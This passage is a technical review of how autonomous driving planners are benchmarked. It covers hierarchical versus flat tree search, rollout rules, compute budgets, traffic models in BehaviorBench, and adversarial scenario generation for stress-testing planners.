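| 4 | 625 | 324 | 1,024 |
| 7 | 78,125 | 8,748 | 65,536 |

The hierarchy reduces the number of combinations only if macro-actions last at least three steps with three primitives per macro-action, or at least seven steps with four. With shorter macro-actions, the hierarchy adds choices, many of them duplicates. For example, if both "overtake" and "to desired velocity" allow acceleration, the search has to gather separate results for the same physical action.

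Start conditions reduce the number of macro-actions available. In the double merge, both cars begin in their desired lane at their desired speed, which rules out "merge in" and "to desired velocity". The car in the left lane cannot start "overtake" either, because there is no lane further left. At the first step it can only "make room", so the upper level adds nothing to its search. More macro-actions become available after it brakes or changes lane.

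Results from video games also suggest that macro-actions do not always help. According to *General Video Game AI* (2018), MCTS with options beat ordinary MCTS in games with small levels or few moving objects but did worse in bigger games, where the options became too long. A simpler macro-action, repeating one action for a fixed number of steps, lowered average performance across games, but in certain games MCTS lost every time without it.

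### The double merge test

Kurzer and colleagues compared hierarchical and flat search in the scenario where two cars must share the only lane between parked vehicles. They varied the number of iterations and the maximum search depth, and ran each combination 30 times. For each combination, they plotted one car's average return, with bars marking the upper and lower quartiles. That return included the other car's rewards, weighted by the cooperation factor.

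Flat search had the higher return with few iterations, but the hierarchical planner overtook it above about 100 iterations and levelled off at a clearly higher return. Kurzer and colleagues put the usual budget at around 1,000 iterations, well within the range where the hierarchical planner led.

The result is good evidence that the hierarchy gives a better plan than flat search at the same number of iterations, provided that number is large enough. It is weaker evidence that the hierarchy converges faster. If the required return was low enough for flat search to reach within its first 100 iterations, flat search was probably faster. If only the hierarchical planner reached the required return, the difference cannot be expressed as a finite speed-up.

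Kurzer and colleagues say that their planner converges to a higher optimum. But flat search over the same horizon cannot have a lower optimum, because every hierarchical plan is also a sequence of primitive actions that flat search could have chosen. Flat search's lower return therefore probably means that it was still far from its optimum at the largest budget tested. It could also have settled on a poor equilibrium, which the convergence proof by Kocsis and Szepesvári does not rule out because it covers only a single decision-maker.

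The graph also plots undiscounted return, although the planner discounts rewards when it searches. A search can therefore improve its discounted return without raising the plotted return. The plotted return alone does not show how many of the 30 runs ended with both cars past the obstacle, so a success rate at each budget would have made the curves easier to interpret.

### Why looking further ahead made flat search worse

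Greater search depth lowered the return of flat search but not that of the hierarchical planner. Kurzer and colleagues attribute the drop to the random rollouts. For example, if one random step in ten ends in a crash, a rollout of 5 steps survives 59 per cent of the time, one of 10 steps 35 per cent, and one of 20 steps 12 per cent. If a crash scores −100 points and a safe drive scores 10, a good first action gets an average return of −35 with 5-step rollouts and −87 with 20-step rollouts.

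The rollouts in flat search simulated a driver who would steer at random for the next half minute, so nearly every action looked bad and the search could not tell a sensible lane change from a dangerous one. Braking looked least bad because a slow car takes longer to reach anything it could hit. Flat search therefore often braked to a standstill, which was reasonable given those rollouts.

A longer horizon does not always have this effect. When Jin and colleagues extended their planner's horizon from 4 to 9 seconds, the share of drives that missed their goal fell from 1.1 per cent to zero, and there were no collisions at either setting. Their simulated car follows its lane and brakes for the vehicle in front, so the later part of the simulation still resembles driving.

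The rollouts in DeCoH-MCTS are also random, except that each car first picks a macro-action and then a primitive action within it. Two features may have protected the planner. The limited choice of primitive actions within each macro-action may make the simulated driving less erratic, and bounded returns keep a crash after an overtake from counting against the lane change that began the overtake. A tester could turn these features off one at a time to find out which one matters.

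### How much of the gap is due to the rollouts?

The 2018 test included a second version of the hierarchical planner, with domain knowledge about overtaking built into its rollouts. It learned in fewer iterations and reached about the same return. Flat search got no comparable help, so the test cannot show how much a better rollout rule would have narrowed the gap between flat and hierarchical search.

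A fair test needs four planners: flat and hierarchical search, each with random rollouts and with rollouts that brake for obstacles. Suppose their returns at 1,000 iterations were:

| | Random rollouts | Rollouts that brake |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 20 | 70 |
| Hierarchical | 80 | 80 |

In this invented example, the hierarchy appears to add 60 points when both planners use random rollouts, but adding a braking rule to flat search gains 50 of those points without any macro-actions. If flat search with the braking rule scored only 30, the case for the hierarchy would be much stronger.

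The true size of the gap between hierarchical and flat search is unknown, but the rollout rule matters in flat search. In the planner of Tomov and colleagues, which has no macro-actions, IDM rollouts produced better driving than constant-speed ones when the search started with no preference among actions. Kurzer and colleagues attribute the collapse of deep flat search to its rollouts, so a braking rule would probably close a good part of the gap. But the hierarchical planner beat flat search without any built-in knowledge, so some advantage may well remain.

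### Iterations are not time

A car has limited time to plan, so the two searches should be compared at equal computing time rather than equal iterations. An iteration of DeCoH-MCTS takes more work than one of flat search, because each car has to select at two levels and the program has to assign rewards to macro-actions. If each iteration took twice as long, DeCoH-MCTS at 1,000 iterations should be compared with flat search at 2,000. Rollout depth also affects computing time, since a 20-step rollout requires about four times as much simulation as a 5-step one.

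The laptop tests by Tomov and colleagues show how much the time per iteration can vary. Their planner, TreeIRL, can use either a small neural network or a simple rule at each stage of the search. The network can serve as the prior, which determines the actions the search tries first. It can also choose the actions in the rollouts, or replace the rollouts by estimating the return directly. The last column is a rough estimate of how many iterations would fit into the 100 milliseconds available on the car, assuming that time grows in proportion to the number of iterations.

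| Prior | Estimating the return | Time for 400 iterations | Iterations in 100 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Network rollouts | 912 ms | 44 |
| None | Network rollouts | 569 ms | 70 |
| None | Direct network estimate | 49 ms | 820 |
| Network | IDM rollouts | 46 ms | 880 |
| None | IDM rollouts | 10 ms | 4,000 |
| None | Constant-speed rollouts | 5 ms | 8,200 |

These times include turning the search tree into 100 complete trajectories, for which the planner extends each promising branch to the end of the 8-second horizon. The configuration in the top row uses the network for this step too, while the others use IDM. Between otherwise identical configurations, using the network instead of IDM for this step adds about 120 to 140 milliseconds. The top configuration would therefore miss the deadline even if the search took no time, and its 44 iterations are only nominal.

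With IDM rollouts, the planner could run about 90 times as many iterations in the same time as with the network used throughout, but its driving stopped improving at about 400 iterations. The useful comparison is therefore between a few dozen guided iterations and several hundred simple ones, which is hard to see on a graph with iterations on the horizontal axis.

Guidance did not clearly improve the driving, even when every configuration had 400 iterations. Using the network as a prior or in the rollouts led to fewer collisions but also less progress. Tomov and colleagues suspect that the network learned to be cautious everywhere because it received information only about the ego vehicle and the car in front, and so could not predict when another car would cut in.

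Other planners limit their search differently. The planner in *An Extended Horizon Tactical Decision-Making for Automated Driving* (Essalmi, Garrido and Nashashibi, 2025) chooses among six manoeuvres and stops searching after 50 states or one second. Fifty states are only enough to cover every combination of two manoeuvres, with a few left over. The median search took 196 milliseconds, or 114 when the planner pruned unpromising branches. Without pruning, some searches took far longer than the median, which would be dangerous in a planner that had to meet a deadline. However, Essalmi and colleagues acknowledge that pruning may remove the best plan.

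### Guiding the search with a neural network

A network can reduce the number of iterations by directing the search to good actions early on. Peridis and colleagues add a third term to the usual selection rule:

$$Q(s,a) + C_b\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}} + C_{pb}\,\frac{P(s,a)}{N(s,a)+1}$$

$P(s,a)$ is the probability that the network assigns to action $a$ in state $s$. $C_b$ sets the strength of exploration, and $C_{pb}$ sets the strength of the network's guidance. The formula's last term, which carries this guidance, falls to half its initial value after one trial of an action and to a tenth after nine, so the choice of action gradually depends more on the search results.

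The test used a simulated motorway without lanes, where each car ran its own search. The network had learned from searches with 1,000 iterations. The table gives the average number of collisions per hour of traffic over five runs.

| Iterations | Search alone, 5,400 cars/h | With network, 5,400 cars/h | Search alone, 12,000 cars/h | With network, 12,000 cars/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90.0 | 113.8 | 384.8 | 400.8 |
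| 50 | 27.4 | 29.8 | 63.6 | 95.4 |
| 100 | 7.6 | 0 | 16.8 | 10.4 |
| 200 | 2.6 | 0 | 9.2 | 0 |
| 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The curves cross here too. At 30 and 50 iterations, the search guided by the network did slightly worse than the unguided one, perhaps because the network's guidance suits a longer search. In the lighter traffic, the guided search reached zero collisions at 100 iterations and the unguided search at 500. The tested budgets give a fivefold speed-up, but the true factor could be anywhere from about 2 to 10, because Peridis and colleagues tested no budgets between 50 and 100 or between 200 and 500.

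Both searches ended with zero collisions and nearly the same average speed, so the network saved iterations without noticeably improving the final driving. Without search, the network caused 22 collisions an hour in the lighter traffic, fewer than either search at 50 iterations but more than either at 100.

The network speeds up planning only if its advice takes less time to compute than the search iterations it saves. Before each search, the program computes this advice for the 241 states nearest the root, which takes 44 milliseconds. If that saves 400 iterations, each one must take more than 0.11 milliseconds for the guided search to finish first. Tomov's fastest useful configuration, with IDM rollouts, needs only about 0.025 milliseconds per iteration, and at that speed the guided search would be slower. Peridis and colleagues point out that much of their overhead comes from combining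 two programming languages, so a better implementation could change this result.

Kurzer and colleagues (2020) limited this computation time by running the network only at the root of the tree. Each run takes up to 5 milliseconds, which is acceptable once per search, but running it at each of 500 new states could take up to 2.5 seconds. For the same reason, they did not use the network in rollouts.

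Averaged over the 15 scenarios, the root-only version improved the success rate by about 18 percentage points at budgets of up to 500 iterations. By 8,000 iterations the advantage had almost disappeared. The average conceals large differences, as two of the scenarios show:

| Scenario | Planner | 100 iterations | 500 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Search alone | 0% | 5% | 49% | 70% |
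| 11 | With network | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | Search alone | 18% | 37% | 70% | 97% |
| 7 | With network | 32% | 52% | 32% | 38% |

In scenario 7, a car can merge ahead of two others, behind them or between them. The network in the table represents good actions as a mixture of two clusters. A version with three clusters did considerably better, reaching 84 per cent at 1,000 iterations, but it too fell back, to 42 per cent at 8,000. Kurzer and colleagues suggest that a third cluster helps because there are three ways to merge, but that does not explain why more searching made the guided planner worse.

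The newest planners often combine a network and a search so closely that it is hard to tell which is responsible for the results. In *HYPE* (Yu, Jordan and colleagues, 2025), a network proposes three trajectories, and the planner runs 200 iterations of MCTS around each. The search tries small changes in acceleration and steering, and the rollouts follow the proposals with a little random noise instead of choosing actions without guidance. To limit branching, the planner allows a state visited $v$ times at most $2\sqrt{v}$ successors, so a state with 25 visits can have up to ten.

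In 200 nuPlan scenarios with reactive traffic, the network alone had a collision rate of 6 per cent and the full planner 0.5 per cent. With log replay, the rates were 6.5 and 2 per cent. This is strong evidence that adding the search makes the planner safer than the network alone. The results do not show how many iterations the network's proposals save, which would require running the same search without them at several iteration budgets.

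*Learning-Guided Planning in Large Dynamic Action Spaces* (2026) includes that kind of comparison for a different problem, routing a mobile charger that serves many devices. The search ran with and without guidance from a trained network, with 2,048 simulated transitions per decision in both cases and everything else unchanged. Removing the guidance lowered survival by 8.8 percentage points, and the guided search did better in all ten scenarios. Removing the search and following the network directly lowered survival by only 1.4 points. Most of the benefit on this problem came from what the network had learned, and the search added a small improvement.

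More search does not always help once the actions are good. *Motion Planning in Compressed Representation Spaces* (2026) describes a nuPlan planner that builds its plan from learned manoeuvres. It worked best when it looked three manoeuvres ahead and kept only the two most promising partial plans at each stage.

### Search convergence and training speed

A neural network's learning curve may look much like a search's convergence curve, but its horizontal axis measures training, which happens before the car drives and doesn't count towards the 100 milliseconds. The network in TreeIRL trained for 40 million simulated steps. Kurzer and colleagues' 2020 network learned from about 1.3 million actions, which they collected by solving random versions of their 15 scenarios 85 times each.

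DeCoH-MCTS needs no training beforehand. If a guided planner reaches the same quality in a fifth of the iterations, some of the computation has moved from the car to a data centre. This is usually worthwhile, but the developer may have to repeat the training for new roads or traffic. The 2020 test used the same 15 types of scenario as the training data, so the 18-point gain may not hold for other types.

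Search can also speed up training, even if the planner doesn't use it while driving. *FactorDrive* (2026) uses up to six MCTS simulations to look for a good answer to each difficult training example, and saves good answers for reuse in later rounds. Improving that search could shorten training or improve the model, but would not be evidence that a planner can search faster while driving.

### How to produce a fair convergence curve

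The horizontal axis should show time, measured on the same processor for every planner. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) gave tree search and plain random sampling equal time because the tree search does more work per sample. For the double merge, budgets of 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 milliseconds would cover both sides of the usual deadline. Also recording iterations and simulated steps would show whether a planner gained from better choices or faster code. The results should also include the slowest searches, because a median gives little information about missed deadlines.

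Both planners should be tuned with equal effort, on scenarios that the final test does not use. Identical settings are not enough, because the exploration constant has to suit the size of the returns, and bounded returns inside a macro-action are usually smaller than those for the whole drive. The same constant can therefore make the hierarchical planner explore more than the flat one. The tester should run each planner at several depths, such as 5, 10 and 20 steps, and publish all the curves. Comparing only the deepest searches would exaggerate the benefit of the hierarchy, since random rollouts hurt flat search most at that depth.

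All planners should start from the same set of positions and speeds. The results should include a curve for each of the four combinations of search and rollout rule, and one for a car that brakes to a halt. If flat search only matches the braking car's return, its curve has levelled off because the planner no longer attempts to merge.

The tester has to choose the required quality before seeing any results, for example that both cars pass the obstacle without a collision in 95 per cent of runs. The time to reach it should be the smallest budget after which the planner never drops below that level. In scenario 7 of the 2020 tests, the guided search with two clusters first passed 50 per cent at 500 iterations and then fell below it again, so using the first pass would make the search look faster than it was. If a planner never meets the requirement, the tester should report that it failed within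 the largest budget.

Comparing final plans requires some evidence that the searches have finished. Flat search may level off far from the best plan, so a levelled-off curve is not enough. In a four-step version of the double merge, two cars have 390,625 joint plans, few enough for the tester to simulate them all offline and find the true optimum. If both cars are fully cooperative, they maximise the same total reward, so the tester can compare the curves with a single best value.

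Longer problems need another method. *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (2026) describes a search that computes guaranteed bounds on the value of each action and stops once they prove which first action is best. In small grid worlds, the search often proved the best first action in about half or more of its decisions after 100 to 200 simulations, and in nearly all of them after 500 to 1,000 over much of the range tested. Traffic with several cars is a much larger problem, so useful bounds may be hard to obtain.

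A fixed budget is also less appropriate for a planner that can tell when to stop searching. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) trains a separate policy to decide how long to search before each action, since a better decision may arrive too late. For such a planner, the tester can set a maximum time per decision and plot driving quality against the average time used. The planner may need hardly any search on an empty road, which leaves more time for situations such as two cars approaching the same gap.

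## Testing the planner against drivers who break its assumptions

Kurzer and colleagues tested a planner that assumes other drivers share its reward function and consider its interests. The bottleneck test, which addresses the third goal of the 2018 evaluation, adds a driver who breaks this assumption.

### The oncoming car that never gives way

The ego vehicle had to get around a parked car while an oncoming car held a constant speed of 5 to 17 m/s. When the oncoming car was slow, the ego vehicle sped up and went first. When it was fast, the ego vehicle let it pass before driving around the parked car.

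The planner can correctly decide to wait even if it mispredicts the other driver at every step. Suppose the oncoming car is travelling at 14 m/s, and the search predicts that it will slow by 4 m/s over the next 2 seconds to let the ego vehicle through. The car would then cover 24 metres, but it keeps its speed and covers 28. The next search starts from the real positions, with the car 4 metres closer than predicted and still travelling at 14 m/s. It may predict braking again, but there is less time left for braking to help. Eventually, going first ends in a collision in so many simulated futures that waiting has the higher return.

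Replanning helps only while the ego vehicle can still stop and wait behind the parked car. With the braking used in Zhou's thesis, a vehicle travelling at 15 m/s needs about 56 metres to do so.

The test breaks the planner's assumption only slightly. The oncoming car's desired speed equals its actual speed, so a driver with the planner's reward function would also hold that speed unless the ego vehicle needed room. A planner that assumed everyone holds their speed would predict this car perfectly. The test therefore cannot show whether modelling other drivers as cooperative helped or hindered the planner.

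Kurzer and colleagues plot the cars' paths at several speeds but don't report the number of runs or a failure rate. The search is partly random, so the ego vehicle might get through safely in one run and not in the next. The oncoming driver is also not hostile and never changes speed. At 8 m/s, the oncoming car would reach the parked car after 11.9 seconds, about 5 seconds after an ego vehicle that accelerates early. If the oncoming car began accelerating at 2 m/s² after 3 seconds, it would arrive after 8.3 seconds, leaving a margin of only 1.5 seconds.

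### Eight kinds of traffic in the same scenes

BehaviorBench, the 2026 benchmark by Distelzweig and colleagues, varies the other drivers much more widely. It includes the 1,000 Interactive1k scenes, each about 9 seconds long. The tested planner drives one car in each scene, and the test is repeated with eight kinds of traffic:

- **IDM** and **log replay** are the two older models and count as two kinds.
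- **Self-play** cars all run copies of one policy, whose reward in training covered only reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road.
- **SMART** cars run a network that imitates recorded human driving, half a second at a time.
- **Aggressive, normal and cautious** cars, which count as three kinds, all run a second self-play network that takes its reward weights as an input. Changing the weights changes the driving style.
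- **Mixed** traffic combines those three styles in one scene.

The aggressive setting has a speed limit of 45 m/s and a tenth of the normal collision penalty. The cautious setting has a limit of 10 m/s and penalises any time to collision under 8 seconds. Pedestrians and cyclists follow their recorded paths in every version.

A drive scores zero if the ego vehicle causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. Otherwise its score is

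$$S = 0.2\,S_{\text{comfort}} + 0.5\,S_{\text{alignment}} + 0.3\,S_{\text{centring}}$$

where the last two terms measure how well the car keeps to the direction and the middle of its lane. The table gives average scores, multiplied by 100, for five planners. Three of them use the same IDM, SMART and self-play models that drive the traffic. PDM is the rule-based planner that cannot change lanes, and the hybrid combines PDM with the self-play network.

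| Traffic | IDM planner | PDM | SMART planner | Self-play planner | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 20.61 | 29.23 | 33.84 | 59.45 | 73.98 |
| SMART | 15.74 | 30.44 | 36.76 | 47.23 | 62.90 |
| IDM | 15.11 | 24.11 | 28.13 | 45.08 | 57.10 |
| Log replay | 12.17 | 20.68 | 38.29 | 37.07 | 52.37 |
| Aggressive | 11.22 | 20.76 | 23.68 | 46.47 | 53.21 |
| Normal | 7.95 | 14.02 | 18.77 | 42.57 | 46.98 |
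| Mixed | 7.76 | 12.69 | 14.92 | 42.57 | 44.88 |
| Cautious | 5.36 | 8.42 | 9.96 | 40.14 | 39.10 |

Cautious traffic was harder than aggressive traffic for every planner. Cautious cars often stop at a junction and stay there, and in one scene a car waited at the entrance until the simulation ended. A planner that cannot get around them misses its goal and may also run into them. The SMART planner caused collisions in 35.7 per cent of drives in cautious traffic and 17.9 per cent in aggressive traffic.

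### How much of the drop is overfitting?

The self-play planner scored 59.45 in self-play traffic and 45.08 in IDM traffic, a drop of 24 per cent. The IDM planner, PDM and the SMART planner never trained with self-play traffic, but their scores also dropped, by between 17 and 27 per cent. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that the self-play planner has overfitted to the drivers it trained with, but the scores alone are weak evidence of this because self-play cars are evidently easier to drive among.

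At-fault collisions are better evidence. A separate breakdown of the results gives these rates, in per cent of drives:

| Planner | Self-play traffic | IDM traffic | Log replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM planner | 1.5 | 1.7 | 3.6 |
| PDM | 0.9 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| SMART planner | 3.5 | 14.3 | 8.7 |
| Self-play planner | 0.5 | 4.0 | 21.2 |
| Hybrid | 0.3 | 0.8 | 11.5 |

The self-play planner's collision rate was eight times higher in IDM traffic than in its own, and over 40 times higher with log replay. No planner without a self-play component showed increases that large, although the SMART planner's rate quadrupled in IDM traffic. Log replay exaggerates the problem because the recorded cars do not react. PDM had few collisions with log replay partly because it rarely got far. It reached its goal in 21 per cent of the drives, compared with 64 per cent for the self-play planner.

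The self-play planner reached its goal in 96.9 per cent of drives in its own traffic and 80.2 per cent in IDM traffic. At-fault collisions and road departures account for only about 4 points of this 17-point drop. The rest comes from drives in which the planner ran out of time or another car hit it.

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* tested for overfitting in the opposite direction, using policies trained only against log replay. These policies caused collisions in 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of log-replay tests, but in 0.8 to 1.2 per cent when copies of the policy drove every car. They did worse in this unfamiliar traffic even though self-play traffic was the easier kind in BehaviorBench. Overfitting to the training traffic is therefore real, though neither study shows exactly how much of the self-play planner's drop it explains.

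Distelzweig and colleagues tested the self-play planner at intervals over 100 billion training steps, or more than 300 years of driving for a single car. Its collision rate stayed near zero in self-play traffic but remained about ten times higher in IDM traffic, with no steady decline. A more detailed reward that included comfort and lane keeping widened the gap. Longer training probably did not help because the other cars in training run the same policy and learn to avoid the same conflicts, so more training adds few encounters with drivers who behave differently.

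### The hybrid planner

At each step, the hybrid follows PDM's best proposal if its score is above zero. It uses the self-play network only if all 15 proposals would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress. It then simulates the network's eight most probable actions for one second each and picks the one with the highest score.

This raised the self-play planner's score in seven of the eight kinds of traffic and cut its collision rate in IDM traffic from 4.0 to 0.8 per cent. In cautious traffic, the two planners' scores were too close to separate. The hybrid still scored 17 points lower in IDM traffic than in self-play traffic, so it is no less sensitive to how other drivers behave.

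The one-second simulation assumes that other cars keep their speed and direction. On Interactive1k, simulating further ahead gradually lowered the score. Distelzweig and colleagues attribute this to the fixed predictions, which leave out how other drivers would respond and so make the planner too careful in dense traffic. The 2018 planner has the opposite problem in the bottleneck, where it assumes a response that does not occur.

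### Varying the drivers during training

Self-play can produce drivers that behave differently from one another. Using a technique called reward conditioning, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues gave each car in GigaFlow its own random reward weights and let the policy see only the weights of the car it was driving. Some cars drove cautiously, others were likely to run red lights, and a few were willing to drive against the traffic. Because the policy could not see the other cars' weights, it had to learn to handle all these kinds of drivers.

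On the benchmark built from the Waymo data, the resulting policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and its developers judged that it could have avoided only five of them. Most of the rest involved IDM cars swerving into it or scenes that began with two road users overlapping. Distelzweig and colleagues agree that reward conditioning works well but object that it needs an enormous amount of training. They add that the designer no longer has to choose a single reward but must still choose a range for each weight.

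Reward conditioning can make a policy worse when it is trained for few steps. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) trained policies for 1.5 billion steps, compared with more than a trillion for GigaFlow. Randomising three reward weights increased the collision rate from 1.9 to 4.6 per cent in self-play, and from 9.6 to 11.0 per cent with log replay on nuPlan.

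One training method gives half the cars an extra reward for making the policy less certain about how to drive the cars nearest to them. The other half have to cope with the resulting situations. This reduced the share of unfinished nuPlan drives from 1.3 to 0.4 per cent, but the collision rate hardly changed, and in self-play it rose slightly. The method seems to help cars get through difficult situations more than it helps them avoid collisions.

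With 100 billion training steps, reward conditioning looks more useful. In *CounterPlay*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a conditioned policy with the BehaviorBench recipe and tested it in the normal style. They then trained it further on its own failures. When a car failed to reach its goal, they restarted from an earlier moment and tried five styles, from cautious to aggressive. The policy learned to imitate a retry if it succeeded without causing trouble for other cars and did so again when repeated.

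| Traffic | Self-play with one reward | With reward conditioning | With conditioning and retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 59.45 | 66.84 | 73.53 |
| SMART | 47.23 | 59.00 | 65.53 |
| IDM | 45.08 | 48.95 | 59.73 |
| Log replay | 37.07 | 55.68 | 63.51 |
| Average over all eight | 45.1 | 58.5 | 66.6 |

The gain from the first column to the second comes partly from conditioning and partly from the conditioned policy's additional rewards for comfort and lane keeping, both of which count directly towards the score. The conditioned policy also caused collisions in fewer drives, 3.8 per cent on average compared with about 6.1 per cent for the planner in the first column. It still did worst in IDM traffic, where its score improved by less than 4 points.

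The policy most often failed by waiting until time ran out, which happened in 23 per cent of drives. The retries fixed 46 per cent of these cases, while the same amount of ordinary self-play fixed 5 per cent. Changing the style was essential, since retries in the original style raised the average score only to 59.8. Aggressive retries alone raised it to 65.8, so much of the benefit came from teaching an overcautious policy to go instead of waiting. The full method also reduced at-fault collisions from 3.8 to 2.6 per cent, so the higher score did not come from taking more risks.

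Random weights do not guarantee equally varied driving. Sisask and colleagues found that changing the penalty for leaving the road made no difference above a quarter of its maximum. In about half of the collisions, at least one car had a collision penalty below a tenth of the maximum, although such cars appear in only 19 per cent of random pairs. The other car's penalty mattered little, which suggests that a careful driver has limited ability to avoid a careless one. Although their policy had trained with such drivers, it still relied too much on others to cooperate.

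Adding self-play to a training mix may bring no benefit. *DriveZero (2026)* compared a policy trained among log-replay and IDM cars with versions in which copies of the policy also drove up to ten other vehicles. Average results over six closed-loop tests were similar, even though the self-play versions had twice as many training updates.

A small amount of human driving data is another possible remedy. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, a network first learned to imitate 30 minutes of recorded driving. A self-play policy then trained with a penalty for actions to which this network assigned a low probability. The policy's at-fault collision rate with log replay was 0.7 per cent, compared with 2.1 per cent without the penalty. With three hours of recordings, the share of at-fault collisions with an impact above 15 miles per hour fell from 23 to 2 per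 cent. On the 200 hardest scenes, however, the policies trained with human data still caused collisions in 2.1 to 2.8 per cent of drives.

### How realistic the traffic is

A planner may do badly in unfamiliar traffic because the traffic is unrealistic. Distelzweig and colleagues used the metrics of the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge to measure how realistic each traffic model was. They let each model drive all the cars in a scene 32 times and compared the cars' motion, interactions and use of the road with the recording.

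| Traffic on Interactive1k | Overall realism | Motion | Interaction | Use of the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded driving | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| SMART | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Normal | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Aggressive | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Cautious | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Mixed | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| IDM | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Self-play | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
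| Random actions | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.46 |

The recordings score only 0.80, so SMART comes close to the highest score one could expect. The self-play planner and the hybrid get their best scores in self-play traffic, but that traffic is the least realistic apart from random actions, so a high score there is poor evidence of how a planner would cope with human drivers.

Because one model drives every car, these figures do not measure how realistically the traffic responds to a planner that does something unusual, which is when a test needs realistic responses. Log replay would match the recording perfectly by this measure, even though its traffic does not respond to the planner.

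Realistic traffic can also make a test easier. Peng and colleagues replaced the IDM cars in nuPlan with a learned traffic model and ran the same planners again. On a set of ordinary scenes, an IDM planner's score fell from 72.4 to 70.8, while that of the learned Diffusion-Planner rose from 83.2 to 88.5. An ego vehicle that repeated the human driver's recorded path scored 75.9 among IDM cars and 94.3 in the learned traffic. IDM traffic had lowered the scores for ordinary human driving, which made planners that drive like people look worse than they were.

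A more realistic model can be a worse driver. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, a version of SMART scored 0.755 for realism, compared with 0.725 for the self-play policy with 30 minutes of human data, but the SMART model caused more than twice as many collisions with log replay. Testers therefore need to choose traffic models and planners by different criteria.

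### Keeping training traffic and test traffic apart

A planner should never be tested only in the traffic used to train it. A search planner such as the 2018 one needs no training, but it should also be tested against drivers who don't behave as its search assumes. The overtaking test didn't do this, since all three cars ran copies of the planner. A tester could repeat it with the middle car controlled by IDM, then with the middle car holding its speed, and count how often the rear car still gets past safely.

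At least one traffic model in the final test should be unrelated to anything the developers used for training or tuning. Changing the settings of a familiar model is not enough. In BehaviorBench, the aggressive, normal and cautious cars all run the same network, which is also the conditioned policy that Wei and colleagues tested. Half of the eight kinds of traffic this policy faces are therefore copies of itself with different driving styles.

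Running a simple planner such as PDM in every kind of traffic also helps, because its results indicate how hard each kind is. The tester should publish the results for each kind separately, because an average at-fault collision rate of 6.1 per cent for the self-play planner would hide a range from 0.5 to 21.2 per cent. The planners' ranking can also depend on the traffic. The self-play planner beats the SMART planner in seven of the eight kinds but falls slightly behind it with log replay.

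## Searching for traffic that makes the planner fail

The benchmark by Distelzweig and colleagues has eight kinds of traffic that differ in driving style, but the cars' movements were not chosen to make the planner crash. A planner can do well in all eight and still fail when one car brakes a second earlier than usual. Adversarial testing searches for such cases directly.

### How to generate adversarial traffic

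Adaptive stress testing looks for the likeliest path to a crash. Its inputs are a simulator, a definition of failure, and a model of how likely each movement of the other road users is. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to an IDM car approaching a pedestrian crossing with a desired speed of about 11 m/s. At every step, the search chose each pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of where the pedestrians were and how fast they moved. The search then received a reward:

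$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if there is a collision} \\ -10{,}000 - 1{,}000\,d & \text{if time runs out} \\ -\log(1+M) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian, and $M$ measures how unusual the chosen actions are. The large penalty makes any crash score better than no crash, and the distance term guides the search towards a crash when an attempt fails to produce one. The last term favours crashes that need only ordinary walking and small sensor errors. The output is a complete sequence of actions, which the tester can replay.

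Koren and colleagues compared two ways of running the search, deep reinforcement learning and tree search, in three scenarios. Reinforcement learning needed about a million simulation steps or fewer in each, while they report between 1.85 million and 1.6 billion for tree search. They calculated the tree search figures by multiplying its average by 100 to allow for repeated runs. A single tree search took only about 18,500 steps in the easiest scenario, so reinforcement learning's speed advantage is less general than it looks. Reinforcement learning also found a likelier crash than tree search in all three scenarios.

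*Adaptive Stress Testing* includes a variant of its method that looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another. This variant would be suitable for comparing flat and hierarchical planners, because it would find traffic in which only one of them crashes.

Gradient-based methods start from ordinary traffic and repeatedly adjust the other cars' steering and acceleration. In the method of Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues (2022), in *KING*, the inputs are a map, a starting scene and the driving policy under test. The program simulates 20 seconds of driving and computes a cost:

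$$C = \phi_{\text{ego}} + \lambda\,\phi_{\text{adv}} + \gamma\,\phi_{\text{road}}$$

The first term is the average distance between the ego vehicle and the closest adversary. The other two penalise adversaries for coming too close to each other or to the edge of the road, with weights $\lambda$ and $\gamma$. The program uses a simple model of how a car moves to compute the gradient, which shows how a small change in each control would change the cost. It then changes the controls to lower the cost and simulates the drive again, repeating these steps until the ego vehicle crashes. The output is a fixed path for each adversary.

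KING's gradient leaves out how the ego vehicle would react, although the ego vehicle does react in each new simulation. With three minutes of computing per route, KING found a crash from 82.5 per cent of the starting scenes. A version with the full gradient found crashes from only 75.8 per cent because each step took longer, and the best of five methods without gradients found them from 68.3 per cent.

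*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) introduced STRIVE, which searches a learned model of traffic for scenes likely to make a planner crash. The model turns a short list of numbers for each car into a path and gives the probability of each list. STRIVE starts with a recorded scene, a map and a planner, and does not need to know how the planner works internally. It changes the numbers to bring some car into the planner's path, and penalises improbable values. The penalty is weaker for the car closest to a collision, because the recordings used for training contain no crashes. In the resulting 8-second scenes, a rule-based planner crashed 27.4 per cent of the time, compared with 1.2 per cent in the original scenes.

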